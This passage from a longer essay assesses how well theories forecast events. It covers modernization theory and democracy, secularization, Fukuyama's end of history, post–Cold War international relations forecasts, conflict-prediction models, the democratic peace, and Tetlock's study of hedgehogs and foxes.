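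Boix found that income had a weaker effect on democracy after 1945, which he attributed partly to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both propped up friendly dictators. Between 1850 and 1940, about half the countries with incomes above $3,500 (in 1996 dollars) were democracies. After 1945, the same was true only above $5,500. Forecasting democracy from growth therefore also requires forecasting what the great powers will support, which modernization theory does not cover.

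### China and the recent decline of democracy

In 1996 the economist Henry Rowen used modernization theory to forecast political change in China. He observed that Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed every country with an income of at least $8,000 per person as Free or Partly Free, excluding oil exporters. He expected China to reach about that income by 2015 and to become Partly Free. In *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007) he repeated the forecast and added that China would be Free by 2025, provided its economy and schooling kept growing.

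They did keep growing, but Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* rates China as Not Free, with 9 points out of 100, including −2 out of 40 for political rights. A forecast of "no change" would have been right for both dates. Western governments had also hoped that trade would make China's foreign policy more liberal.

Rowen's reference class left out some cases that counted against his forecast. By Przeworski and Limongi's figures, East Germany, the Soviet Union and Bulgaria had all passed his income level, adjusted for inflation, while still under Communist rule. His list omitted them because those governments had fallen by 1996. *The Longest March* (2018) reran his model and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35, so he may have misapplied the theory. But repeatedly postponing the predicted date is a bad sign, as it was when Samuelson kept postponing the date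 when the Soviet economy would overtake America's.

Modernization theorists assumed that nobody could run a complex economy by command, so rulers would have to share power. China's leaders left most prices and investments to markets while the party kept control of the courts, the press and the army. Without giving voters a choice, they avoided much of the economic problem that Mises and Hayek had described.

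The recent decline of democracy elsewhere also fits the theory poorly. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use expert ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish research project, to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 44 countries becoming more autocratic. For the first time in over fifty years, they do not class the United States as a liberal democracy, although they find its elections largely unaffected.

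V-Dem reports that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Most of that increase comes from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population and which V-Dem now classes as an autocracy. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has fallen by only 10% since 2012 and is back to where it was in 1995. Expert ratings also involve judgment, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. According to Democracy Without Borders (2026), Freedom House counts 106 electoral democracies, the same number as a year earlier, even though more countries have lost freedom than gained it in each of the past twenty years.

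Przeworski and Limongi's threshold has held up fairly well but not perfectly. Thailand's army overthrew an elected government in 2006, when the country's income was close to Argentina's in 1975, and again in 2014, when Thailand was richer. Wealth still makes democracy more likely to survive, as the theory predicted. Its supporters were wrong to extend it to every kind of dictatorship, and they have never been able to use it to predict when a particular dictatorship will fall.

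### Why sociologists expected religion to fade

Max Weber, Émile Durkheim and other founders of sociology expected religion to lose influence in modern societies. The sociologist Jörg Stolz gave a simple version of the argument in an interview with Kalina Anguelova. He said that sick people once went on pilgrimages but now see a doctor, that physicists explain how the universe began, and that insurance and the welfare state provide security. People therefore have less need to pray, though they still can.

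The American sociologist Peter Berger gave another reason in *The Sacred Canopy* (1967). Someone whose whole village shares a religion takes it for granted. In a city with a dozen religions, believers discover that their own is a choice, which makes it easier to doubt. In 1968 Berger told the *New York Times* that by the twenty-first century, believers would probably survive only in "small sects, huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture."

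In 1999 Berger withdrew the forecast and wrote that most of the world was as religious as ever. A religious movement had overthrown the Shah of Iran, Pentecostal churches were growing quickly in Latin America and Africa, and evangelical Christians had become a powerful force in American politics. He now saw Western Europe, and a small class of highly educated people elsewhere, as the exceptions. He still thought modern life exposed people to more religions, but no longer thought this usually made them give up their own.

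### Stark's market theory

Rodney Stark, another American sociologist, wanted to abandon the theory altogether. In *Secularization, R.I.P.* (1999), he noted that people had been predicting the end of religion for almost three centuries. He also argued that medieval Europeans had been less devout than scholars supposed, so there had been no age of faith from which to decline.

Stark, Roger Finke and Laurence Iannaccone proposed a rival theory that treated churches like firms. They assumed that people's demand for religion stays about the same, and that attendance depends on how well churches supply it. A state church has little reason to attract worshippers, because the government pays its clergy whether or not anyone comes. Churches in the United States have to compete for members. Finke and Stark estimated that the share of Americans who belonged to a church rose from 17% in 1776 to 62%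 in 1980, while European churches lost worshippers.

This explained the contrast between America and Europe, which had been a problem for the older theory, but other evidence went against the new theory. Poland and Ireland had little religious competition but high church attendance. Many studies had reported more churchgoing in places with more religious variety, but in 2002 David Voas and colleagues showed that most of those results were unreliable because researchers had calculated both variety and churchgoing from the same membership figures. The two could therefore be correlated even if competition had no effect. The United States then stopped fitting the theory too. The share of Americans with no religion has risen from fewer than one in ten in 1990 to nearly three in ten today, although churches are as free to compete as before.

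### How the secularization thesis regained support

Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart revised the older theory in *Sacred and Secular* (2004). They argued that people rely on religion when they grow up exposed to hunger, disease and violence, and that each generation that grows up safer is less religious. Their theory predicts that religion will decline in rich, secure countries but not in poor ones. They attributed America's religiousness to its high inequality and weak welfare state, which leave many people insecure despite the country's wealth. In 2020 Inglehart reported that 43 of 49 countries had become less religious since about 2007, whereas most of them had become more religious between 1981 and 2007.

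In *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) proposed that people first stop going to services, then religion becomes less important to them, and finally they stop identifying with their parents' religion. Attendance falls first because it takes the most time and effort. Few people pass through all three stages themselves. Parents may still teach their children a religion without practising it much, and children are less likely to believe something their parents do not act on. The whole process takes about 200 years.

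A study of 111 countries compared people under 40 with older people, using Pew Research Center surveys. In Senegal, which is very religious, the young differ from the old only in how often they attend religious services. In Denmark, which is very secular, they differ mainly in whether they identify with a religion. Countries in between show both differences and a third, in how important religion is to people. The same pattern appears in countries with Christian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions, while Muslim countries so far show only its first two stages.

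Israel does not fit, partly because very religious Jews have more children than secular ones. Russia, Serbia and other formerly Communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities do not fit either. The young there are sometimes more religious than the old. Stolz and colleagues suggest that Communist governments had suppressed religion and that nationalists revived it after 1990. The researchers acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

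The study has the same weakness as Lipset's comparison. It treats today's religious countries as an earlier stage of today's secular ones, but Senegal may never become like Denmark. Young people may also become more devout as they age. Following the same countries over time is a better test, but this was possible for only 17 countries, which generally fitted the sequence. Europe's history also fits, since attendance there began to fall in the nineteenth century and membership only in the 1960s. But no African country has reached the third stage, so the forecast for Africa is still untested.

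### Birth rates and the world total

The world can become more religious even as most countries become less so. Suppose 40% of people are religious in a group of rich countries and 95% in an equally populous group of poor countries, giving a world average of 67.5%. A generation later, the shares have fallen to 30% and 90%, but the poor countries' population has doubled while the rich countries' has not grown, so the average has risen to 70%. The University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline* warns that this may happen over the next few decades, because people in poorer countries are more religious and have more children.

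Pew's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of Christians grew by 122 million over the decade, but their share of the world's population fell to 29%. The number of Muslims grew by more than that of all other religions combined, which Middle East Eye's *Islam is world's fastest-growing religion, new Pew study finds* (2025) attributes to natural population growth. People with no religion are older on average and have fewer children than believers, yet their share rose by about one percentage point to 24% because so many people, mostly Christians, left their religion. In 2015 Pew had projected that this share would shrink by 2050, because it expected births among believers to outweigh departures from religion.

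Hinduism Today (2025) reports, from Pew's figures, that the share of people with a religion fell by at least five percentage points in 35 countries over a decade, including 17 points in Australia and Chile and 13 in the United States. Berger retracted his first forecast just before American religion began its steepest recorded decline. That forecast was roughly right about the direction of change in rich countries, but he was wrong to apply it to the whole world and to expect the change within about thirty years.

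### Fukuyama's end of history

Fukuyama set out his argument in the 1989 essay *The End of History?* and the 1992 book *The End of History and the Last Man*. He used "history" in the German philosopher Hegel's sense, to mean the development of ideas about how people should govern themselves, and he expected wars, coups and crises to continue. He thought that fascism and communism had failed and that nobody had a better ideal than liberal democracy. In 1989 he wrote that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas, and that its victory in the real world was incomplete.

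Fukuyama gave two reasons in the book. The first was that countries have to adopt modern science to compete in war and trade, which leads to industry, schooling and markets. He admitted that this need not lead to democracy, and that a dictatorship with free markets might even grow faster. His second reason was therefore that people want others to recognize their dignity, and only democracy recognizes everyone equally. China's growth under one-party rule is compatible with the first reason. It counts against the second only if the Chinese people are content without political rights, which is hard to judge where criticizing the government is dangerous.

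The end-of-history thesis is a claim about ideals, so a coup in a poor country does not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would be a rival system that people in other cultures came to regard as more just, especially if stable and prosperous democracies adopted that system. Samuel Huntington's prediction that civilizations would clash challenged the thesis in a different way, since it was about conflict between states and peoples.

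No rival has clearly met that standard. Political Islam has attracted few people outside Muslim countries, as Fukuyama expected. Many governments admire China's growth and buy its surveillance equipment, but hardly any have copied its political system. Re: Russia cites V-Dem's count of 57 autocracies that hold multiparty elections and 35 that do not, so most autocrats still find it useful to look democratic. Hungary, a member of the European Union, is the closest to a counterexample. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said in 2014 that he was building an "illiberal state" and praised Singapore, China, Russia and Turkey as successes.

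For a while, Fukuyama's optimistic forecast was also more accurate than a forecast of no change. By Boix's measure, 30 to 40% of countries were democracies from 1960 to 1990, and almost two-thirds were by 2000. V-Dem, which uses a different definition, now classifies just under half of countries as democracies.

The thesis was less useful for predicting how people would be governed, because elected leaders can weaken courts and newspapers without offering a rival ideal. Fukuyama told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that he had lacked a theory of how democracies could go backward. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he had argued that any political system, including America's, can decay as organized interests capture the state. He still defended the original claim in 2022, writing that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's long Covid lockdowns showed how badly one-man rule can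 go wrong.

Fukuyama's claim about ideals has survived, partly because he set no date by which the real world had to catch up. "The Last Man", the second half of his 1992 title, refers to a more pessimistic idea. He feared that some people would find peace and equality unsatisfying and would fight against democracy simply to have something to fight for. That describes some of today's discontent better than the theory of a rival ideology does, but he did not say how likely it was.

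## International relations theories since the Cold War

Fukuyama wrote about how countries would govern themselves, while scholars of international relations forecast how they would treat one another after the Cold War. Some of the forecasts these scholars made in the early 1990s are specific enough to check.

Most international relations scholars who made forecasts after the Cold War worked from realism, liberalism or constructivism. Realists argue that because no world government protects states from each other, each state has to look after its own security, so it arms itself or finds allies when a rival becomes too strong. Liberals think trade, democracy and international organizations can make cooperation more attractive than fighting. Liberal institutionalists emphasize organizations such as NATO, which they think help governments keep their promises. Constructivists argue that ideas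 and identities determine what states want and whom they fear. The United States, for example, worries more about a few North Korean nuclear weapons than about hundreds of British ones.

In *International Relations*, Walt (1998) summarized each theory's predictions. Realists expected the great powers to compete openly again, and liberals expected more cooperation. Constructivists made no general forecast, because their theory can't predict which ideas will spread.

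### Gaddis's complaint and Waltz's reply

In 1992 the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that none of the main approaches to international relations had come close to anticipating how the Cold War would end. He considered research based on statistical patterns in past wars, the distribution of power, and long historical trends. He concluded that these supposedly scientific methods forecast no better than the older ones they were meant to replace. Robert Conquest, a historian of the Soviet Union, advised students to switch from political science to history.

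J. David Singer, one of the statistical researchers Gaddis criticized, replied in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* that conditional predictions are more useful to governments than unconditional ones. He gave the example of the diplomat George Kennan, who predicted in 1947 that firm but unprovocative treatment would contain the Soviet Union and eventually make it a more normal power. Singer also recalled a scenario he had published in 1986, in which the Cold War ended abruptly in 1988. He got the year about right, but in his scenario the cause was public revulsion at an American nuclear strike on East Germany.

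Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist, thought Gaddis expected the wrong thing of a theory. He had once written that the Cold War would last as long as the international structure that produced it, a world with two superpowers. In *Interview with Ken Waltz*, Halliday and Rosenberg (1998) record him saying in 1993 that this was "exactly right", and that theory can't predict when such a structure will end. But by the end of 1990, a year before it broke up, the Soviet Union had given up control of Eastern Europe and accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Realists can answer that Soviet power was already declining. But Waltz had not said beforehand how much decline would end the two-superpower structure, so it is hard to tell whether that structure still existed.

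In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) distinguished a theory about the pressures on all states from a theory about what a particular government will do, much as an economist can describe a market without predicting one firm's decisions. Yet he and other realists did forecast the actions of particular governments.

### Mearsheimer on Europe without the superpowers

Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, forecast that Europe would become much more prone to war if the Cold War ended completely, with Soviet troops leaving Eastern Europe, American and British troops leaving Germany, and NATO no longer functioning as an alliance. He credited the peace since 1945 to Europe being dominated by two powers that were about equally strong and had large nuclear arsenals. After the withdrawals, Europe would have about five major powers. Five powers form ten pairs that could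 go to war, compared with one pair for two powers, and it is harder to predict who will side with whom. He expected the following decades to be less violent than 1900–45 but more violent than 1945–90. He thought Germany would have strong reasons to acquire nuclear weapons, and he recommended that the United States let it do so.

Mearsheimer stated his condition clearly, and in a footnote he called it "quite likely" that some American troops would stay. But in another footnote he wrongly predicted that a united Germany would probably reject NATO in its existing form. The magazine version, *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990), opened with a much less guarded thesis, that "we are likely soon to regret the passing of the Cold War."

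American troops stayed in Europe, though in smaller numbers. NATO has grown from 16 members to 32, and Germany promised again in 1990 not to build nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer had thought Hungary and Romania might fight over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania, but they signed a treaty in 1996 and are now allies.

Europe nevertheless became more violent. Mearsheimer counted at most about 15,000 deaths in European wars between 1945 and 1990. The wars in the former Yugoslavia killed more than 100,000 people in the 1990s, and Russia's war against Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands. The violence he predicted came without the American withdrawal that was supposed to cause it, so it does little to confirm his explanation. He did later identify the most dangerous place, arguing in *Warum herrscht Frieden in Europa* (2009) that the United States was keeping Europe peaceful and that continued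 peace depended on whether it stayed and whether there was serious trouble between Russia and Ukraine.

Van Evera, another realist, made the opposite forecast in *Primed for Peace*. He also discussed the fear that a united Germany would become aggressive again, but expected Europe to stay peaceful. As Walt explains, Van Evera thought that conquest rarely pays, that wars usually come from militarism or extreme nationalism, and that these had largely disappeared from Europe. Both men believed that states have to protect themselves, but they disagreed about how often that leads to war, so their forecasts differed. Liberals also expected peace, because most of Europe would consist of democracies that traded with each other.

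### Waltz on NATO and the next great powers

Waltz predicted in 1993 that NATO would end within years, though perhaps not immediately, because an alliance exists to resist an enemy and NATO's enemy had gone. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he admitted that he had expected NATO to shrink and eventually disappear. He attributed the mistake to "an underestimation of America's folly" in keeping and expanding the alliance, rather than to realist theory.

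Waltz's failed prediction that NATO would end can be blamed on the auxiliary assumption that a country without a strong rival will still behave as realists think it should. Waltz himself wrote that such a country can ignore the pressures of the international system with little short-term harm. If so, his theory ruled out very little that the United States might have done in the 1990s, and he had no good basis for his prediction. Institutionalists correctly expected NATO to survive, because governments find it easier to adapt an existing organization than to build a new one. Waltz replied that NATO survived because the United States wanted it to. Its survival so far is compatible with both explanations, and a better test would be whether it could outlast an American withdrawal.

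In the 1993 interview he predicted "unequivocally" that Japan and Germany, "failing European unity", would become great powers within ten to twenty years. He accepted that their voters did not want this, but he thought a country with a very large economy acquires interests all over the world and will not depend on others to protect them for long. He therefore expected such a country to seek nuclear weapons too.

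By 2013 neither Germany nor Japan had nuclear weapons, and Japan was still spending about 1% of its national income on defense. European integration partly explains why Waltz's forecast failed for Germany, but not why it failed for Japan. Both countries have increased military spending a great deal since 2022, as they have grown more afraid of Russia and China and less confident of American protection. Waltz described these pressures, but they took much longer to work than he expected.

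Waltz's *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993, reprinted 2008) also listed China as a likely great power. He was right about that, and about his claim in 2000 that China's economy could keep growing by 7 to 9% a year for at least another decade. Anyone who extrapolated from China's recent growth would have reached the same conclusion without realist theory.

### Two forecasts about Ukraine in 1993

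In the summer of 1993, *Foreign Affairs* published opposing articles on whether Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Mearsheimer argued that it should, because it could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and no other country would give it a meaningful guarantee. He also thought Ukraine was unlikely to hand the weapons over, but by 1996 it had handed over all of them in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders.

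He was therefore wrong about what Ukraine would do, but he was right about the danger, as Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Nobody can know whether nuclear weapons would have prevented this. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and it might have attacked in the 1990s to stop Ukraine from gaining control of the weapons.

The other article was Samuel Huntington's "The Clash of Civilizations?" Huntington expected the main conflicts of the future to be between civilizations, such as the Western, Islamic and Orthodox ones, because people can change their political opinions more easily than their religion or culture. He wrote that, if civilization is what matters most, violence between Russians and Ukrainians should be unlikely, since both are Slavic and mostly Orthodox. Realism led to the opposite forecast, which was clearly more accurate. Rival theories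 rarely disagree so directly about the same two countries.

Huntington's theory looks stronger when applied to the war in Bosnia and the attacks of September 2001. But many of the deadliest wars since 1993, including those in Congo, Syria and northern Ethiopia, were fought mostly within civilizations. In 2000, Bruce Russett, John Oneal and Michaelene Cox tested the theory on disputes between countries from 1950 to 1992. Once they accounted for distance, alliances, military power and democracy, knowing that two countries belonged to different civilizations did little to help predict disputes between them. Huntington objected that their data ended before the period he was writing about.

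### Does the 2022 invasion vindicate Mearsheimer?

After Russia seized Crimea, Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the West was mainly to blame because it had tried to draw Ukraine into NATO and the European Union. He wrote that great powers do not tolerate a rival's alliance on their borders, and that the United States would not accept a Chinese alliance with Canada or Mexico. In a 2015 lecture he warned that Western policy would end with Ukraine getting "wrecked".

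Many people called Mearsheimer's lecture prophetic after February 2022. But in it he also said that Putin was too smart to try to conquer Ukraine, and he had written in 2014 that doing so would be like swallowing a porcupine. Russia sent troops towards Kyiv in 2022 and later declared four more Ukrainian provinces part of Russia. Mearsheimer replies that the invading army was too small to occupy all of Ukraine, and that Putin originally wanted to force the country to accept neutrality.

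Mearsheimer's supporters point out that in December 2021 Russia demanded a written promise that NATO would stop expanding. His critics point to an essay Putin had published five months earlier, in which he claimed that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. They also note that Ukraine had no early prospect of joining NATO, and that Russia reacted mildly when Finland joined in 2023, although this more than doubled Russia's land border with the alliance. Mearsheimer answers that Ukraine matters far more to Russia's security than Finland does, and that NATO countries were already arming and training Ukraine's army.

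Other realists had given similar warnings. Walt wrote in 1998 that, from a realist perspective, expanding NATO would probably provoke a harsh response, and Waltz thought it would push Russia towards China. But people who blamed Russian imperialism predicted the same event. During Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, the Polish president, Lech Kaczyński, said that Ukraine might be next, and he wanted Ukraine in NATO for that reason.

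The invasion therefore can't settle which side was right about its cause. It supports the realist view that Russia would use force to control a neighbor it considered vital, but not necessarily Mearsheimer's claim that NATO's expansion provoked it. His 1993 article weakens that claim, because he already considered Russia a serious threat to Ukraine before NATO had decided to admit any Eastern European country.

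### Trade and China

Liberals who favored admitting China to the World Trade Organization in 2001 expected that dependence on trade would give China more to lose from a war, and that contact with foreign markets would encourage a freer society and a more cooperative foreign policy.

China has not become freer, and its foreign policy has become more assertive. It has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims there, and fought a deadly border skirmish with India in 2020. In 2001 Mearsheimer predicted, more accurately so far, that a richer China would try to dominate Asia and that trade would not prevent it.

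China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, which is consistent with the claim that trade prevents war. This is weak evidence, because nuclear weapons and American alliances also discourage war. Waltz's favorite counterexample was Europe before 1914, where close economic ties did not prevent the First World War.

### Testing theories on many conflicts

Researchers who study civil wars have enough cases to test forecasts statistically. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) tested how well two influential models of why civil wars begin identified the countries where wars had started. The table shows the results for one of them, by James Fearon and David Laitin, across 107 outbreaks. Lowering the probability above which the model predicts a war catches more wars but produces more false alarms.

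| Alarm raised when the model's probability exceeds | Outbreaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 15 | 66 |

Many of the model's variables were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong relationship. But a significant variable may barely improve a forecast. Suppose mountainous countries have a 3% chance of a civil war each year and flat countries 1%, with 3,000 yearly observations of each. The difference would be highly significant. Yet forecasting 2% for every country gives a Brier score of 0.0196, and forecasting 3% for mountainous countries and 1% for flat ones improves the score only to 0.0195. Ward and colleagues found that removing some significant variables made almost no difference to the model's predictions, and they objected that people based policy advice on those variables.

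A 50% alarm threshold is a harsh test because civil wars start in fewer than 2% of the country-years in such data, so a well-calibrated model will seldom give any country an even chance. At a 10% threshold, about one alarm in five was correct, which is useful but not enough to predict where the next war will start.

Forecasts are more accurate when they look less far ahead and use more recent data. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward et al., 2013) used monthly data to forecast conflict up to six months ahead, and its model was about as accurate for the future as for the previous ten years. The model was accurate in large part because violence tends to continue where it is already happening.

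ViEWS, a conflict-forecasting project based at Uppsala University, has held forecasting competitions. In the first, teams forecast changes in deaths from fighting in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of all the entries did better than the average entry. In the second, teams assigned probabilities to a range of possible death tolls for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. One of the organizers' benchmarks assumed that the coming months would resemble the previous twelve, and it performed strongly. These contests test whole statistical models, so they provide little evidence about realism or liberalism.

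Surveys of scholars come closer to testing the profession as a whole. In the weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion, the Teaching, Research, and International Policy project (TRIP) asked several hundred American international relations scholars whether Russia would use further military force against Ukraine within a year. Just over half said yes, about a fifth said no, and the rest did not know. The majority was right, but a single yes-or-no question can't measure calibration, and many scholars answered when Russian troops were already massing on the border.

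### The democratic peace

The democratic peace, the claim that democracies almost never fight wars against each other, is the best candidate for a regularity that has held. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that republics would stay at peace with each other, and the political scientist Michael Doyle revived the idea in 1983. Jack Levy, another political scientist, called it the closest thing to an empirical law in international relations. The number of democracies has grown greatly since Doyle wrote, so there have been many new cases to test the claim, and there has been no clear war between two established democracies.

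Kenneth Waltz doubted the theory that democracies don't fight each other, arguing that people decide which countries count as democracies after they know who fought whom. Some American scholars admired Germany before 1914 as a modern democracy, with a wide suffrage, honest elections and a free press, and changed their minds during the First World War. Waltz also pointed out that democracies have attacked elected governments by means other than war, as when the United States undermined Salvador Allende in Chile. Some democracies also avoided war with each other for realist reasons. Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, and Christopher Layne argues that fear of third parties held them back, rather than their shared form of government.

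Wars are so rare that reclassifying a single one can change whether the record of peace between democracies looks remarkable. By V-Dem's current count, about 23% of all pairs of countries consist of two democracies. If a dozen wars broke out between randomly chosen pairs, there would be a 4% chance that none was between democracies, but a 19% chance of no more than one. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, and more than a thousand soldiers died. Defenders of the democratic peace theory reply that Pakistan's army planned the operation and was hardly under civilian control, as it showed by seizing power that October.

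The full evidence is stronger than the example because it covers two centuries, and because many democracies are neighbors, and neighbors fight most often. Something else, such as wealth or American protection, could still explain both democracy and peace. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that such a cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to account for the whole relationship.

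Researchers also disagree about why democracies stay at peace with each other. Voters may dislike the losses war brings, or democratic governments may trust one another more. Waltz therefore called the democratic peace a correlation that needs explaining rather than a theory. Without an agreed explanation, researchers cannot easily predict whether the peace would survive if democracies became less liberal. In January 2025, President Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark. If the two countries had fought, people would have argued about whether the United States still counted as a liberal democracy.

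## Tetlock's study of hedgehogs and foxes

Philip Tetlock began scoring political forecasts because experts on the Cold War never seemed to admit they had been wrong. In the early 1980s many liberals thought Ronald Reagan's hard line would strengthen the hardliners in Moscow, while many conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither side expected Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, conservatives said American pressure had left the Soviet leaders no choice, and liberals said those leaders were reacting to their own economic failures. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), a summary of one of his talks, Tetlock saw this as an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which the experts would have concluded they were right whatever had happened.

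Tetlock recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had a doctorate. He collected their forecasts until 2003, scored them himself, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Most questions offered three outcomes that covered every possibility. For example, a country's economy might grow by less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Other questions asked whether apartheid would end without violence and whether Canada would break up. Experts answered questions both about the region they specialized in and about other regions.

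Some accounts of the study report about 28,000 forecasts, and others report 82,361, the figure in Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. The larger number appears to count every probability separately. Dividing it by three gives about 27,450 answered questions.

### How the experts scored

The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when the experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. According to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Someone who gives a 100% chance to events that happen 73% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

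Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces Tetlock's comparison of the experts against simple rules and statistical models. The average expert's score is set at zero, and higher scores are better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Recent base rates, broad reference class | −0.045 |
| Recent base rates, narrow reference class | −0.025 |
| An equal chance for each outcome | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0 |
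| Base rates of the forecast period itself | 0 |
| Recent trend continues, two versions | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

Experts beat the rules that used recent base rates, and tied with one that used the actual frequency of each outcome, which no forecaster could have known in advance. But they lost to rules that extended each country's recent trend, partly because the experts expected too much change. The statistical models, which estimated how a quantity depends on its own past and on related quantities, did best. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) questions how Tetlock built such a model for an event like the end of apartheid, which has no obvious series of past figures.

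Knowing a region well made almost no difference. On average, specialists did about as well as the professionals who were forecasting outside their field.

### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than the "chimp", his nickname for a rule that gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance. The experts did worse than this rule on calibration but better on discrimination, since the rule has none. Isegoria quotes a review saying that the experts did worse than the rule, which is true only of calibration. Many people know the study for the claim that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and the British politician Michael Gove cited it during the Brexit debate when he said people had had enough of experts.

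The nickname also makes the rule sound easier to beat than it is. If three outcomes are equally common, giving each a one-third chance produces an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. Someone who picked an outcome by throwing a dart and claimed to be certain of it would average 0.44. Overconfident people find Tetlock's chimp hard to beat because it gives every outcome the same chance.

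The economist Bryan Caplan writes on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock made only one major comparison between experts and laypeople. The laypeople, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than both the experts and random guessing, so the study did not show that ordinary citizens forecast as well as experts.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock next looked for what distinguished the better forecasters, and found the clearest difference in how they reasoned. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones.

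Tetlock took the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed them from the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Tetlock calls an expert who reasons from one big theory and applies it widely a hedgehog. A fox draws on many partial ideas without committing strongly to any of them. Hedgehogs might be free-marketeers, socialists or environmentalists.

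Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from hedgehog to fox using a questionnaire about how they liked to think. He asked, for example, whether politics is more like a cloud or a clock, and whether people more often give up good ideas too soon or hold on to bad ones too long. When explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs tended to add reasons on one side, with words like "moreover", while foxes kept qualifying their own arguments with "however". Most experts had some of both styles, so the groups overlapped.

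Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. On the scale in the table, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, which is below the chimp's score. This gap of 0.04 is large compared with the other differences Tetlock found between people, but the statistical models beat the foxes by more, 0.055. The best foxes accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs for less than 7%, and the models for 47% on average.

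Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs, and did worst on long-range questions there. Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book gives two possible reasons: a rigid view of the world becomes less accurate the further ahead it is projected, and people who know more may become less flexible. A specialist can also find more facts to support a favorite theory. If that theory identifies a real pressure for change, such as ethnic tension in a federation, a longer period seems to give the pressure more time to bring that change about. Mill warned against inferring an outcome from a tendency in this way.

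### Excuses for failed forecasts

When forecasts failed, the experts used seven kinds of defense:

- The conditions of the forecast were never met, so events did not test it.
- A shock that nobody could have foreseen intervened.
- It almost happened.
- It will still happen, and only the timing was off.
- Politics is too unpredictable for a single miss to mean anything.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
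- Unlikely things sometimes happen, and this was bad luck.

Any of these defenses can be true. Many experts expected Canada to break up, and in 1995 Quebec voted against independence by only 50.6% to 49.4%. But people can also use them to protect any theory. In the book's first chapter, reprinted in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock describes supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who said that the missing weapons would still turn up, or that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the prudent mistake. The obituary that called Ehrlich's famine forecast "premature" used the timing defense.

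Tetlock tested whether experts learned from failed forecasts. Before an event, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely the event would be if that view or a rival view were correct. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, then gives the confidence they should have afterwards. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory, and thinks a government has a 90% chance of surviving if she is right and a 30% chance if her rival is right. If the government falls, her confidence should drop to 36%. When their forecasts failed, foxes made 59% of the required change on average and hedgehogs 19%, so in this example a typical fox would drop to 54% and a typical hedgehog to 72%. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

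Hedgehogs relied on the defenses more than foxes did, so scores that ignored valid defenses might have been unfair to hedgehogs. Tetlock therefore recalculated the scores in several ways. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups and left the gap in place. Adjusting for disputes over what had happened made little difference, because both groups raised them about equally often. He also gave extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100%, but no reasonable amount made up for the hedgehogs' misses.

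Giving forecasters partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs most, because they had missed more often. But they caught up with foxes only when the credit was implausibly generous. Hedgehogs were also reluctant to let their rivals claim near misses, which makes it harder to believe that they were applying a general principle.

### Objections to the questions and the scale

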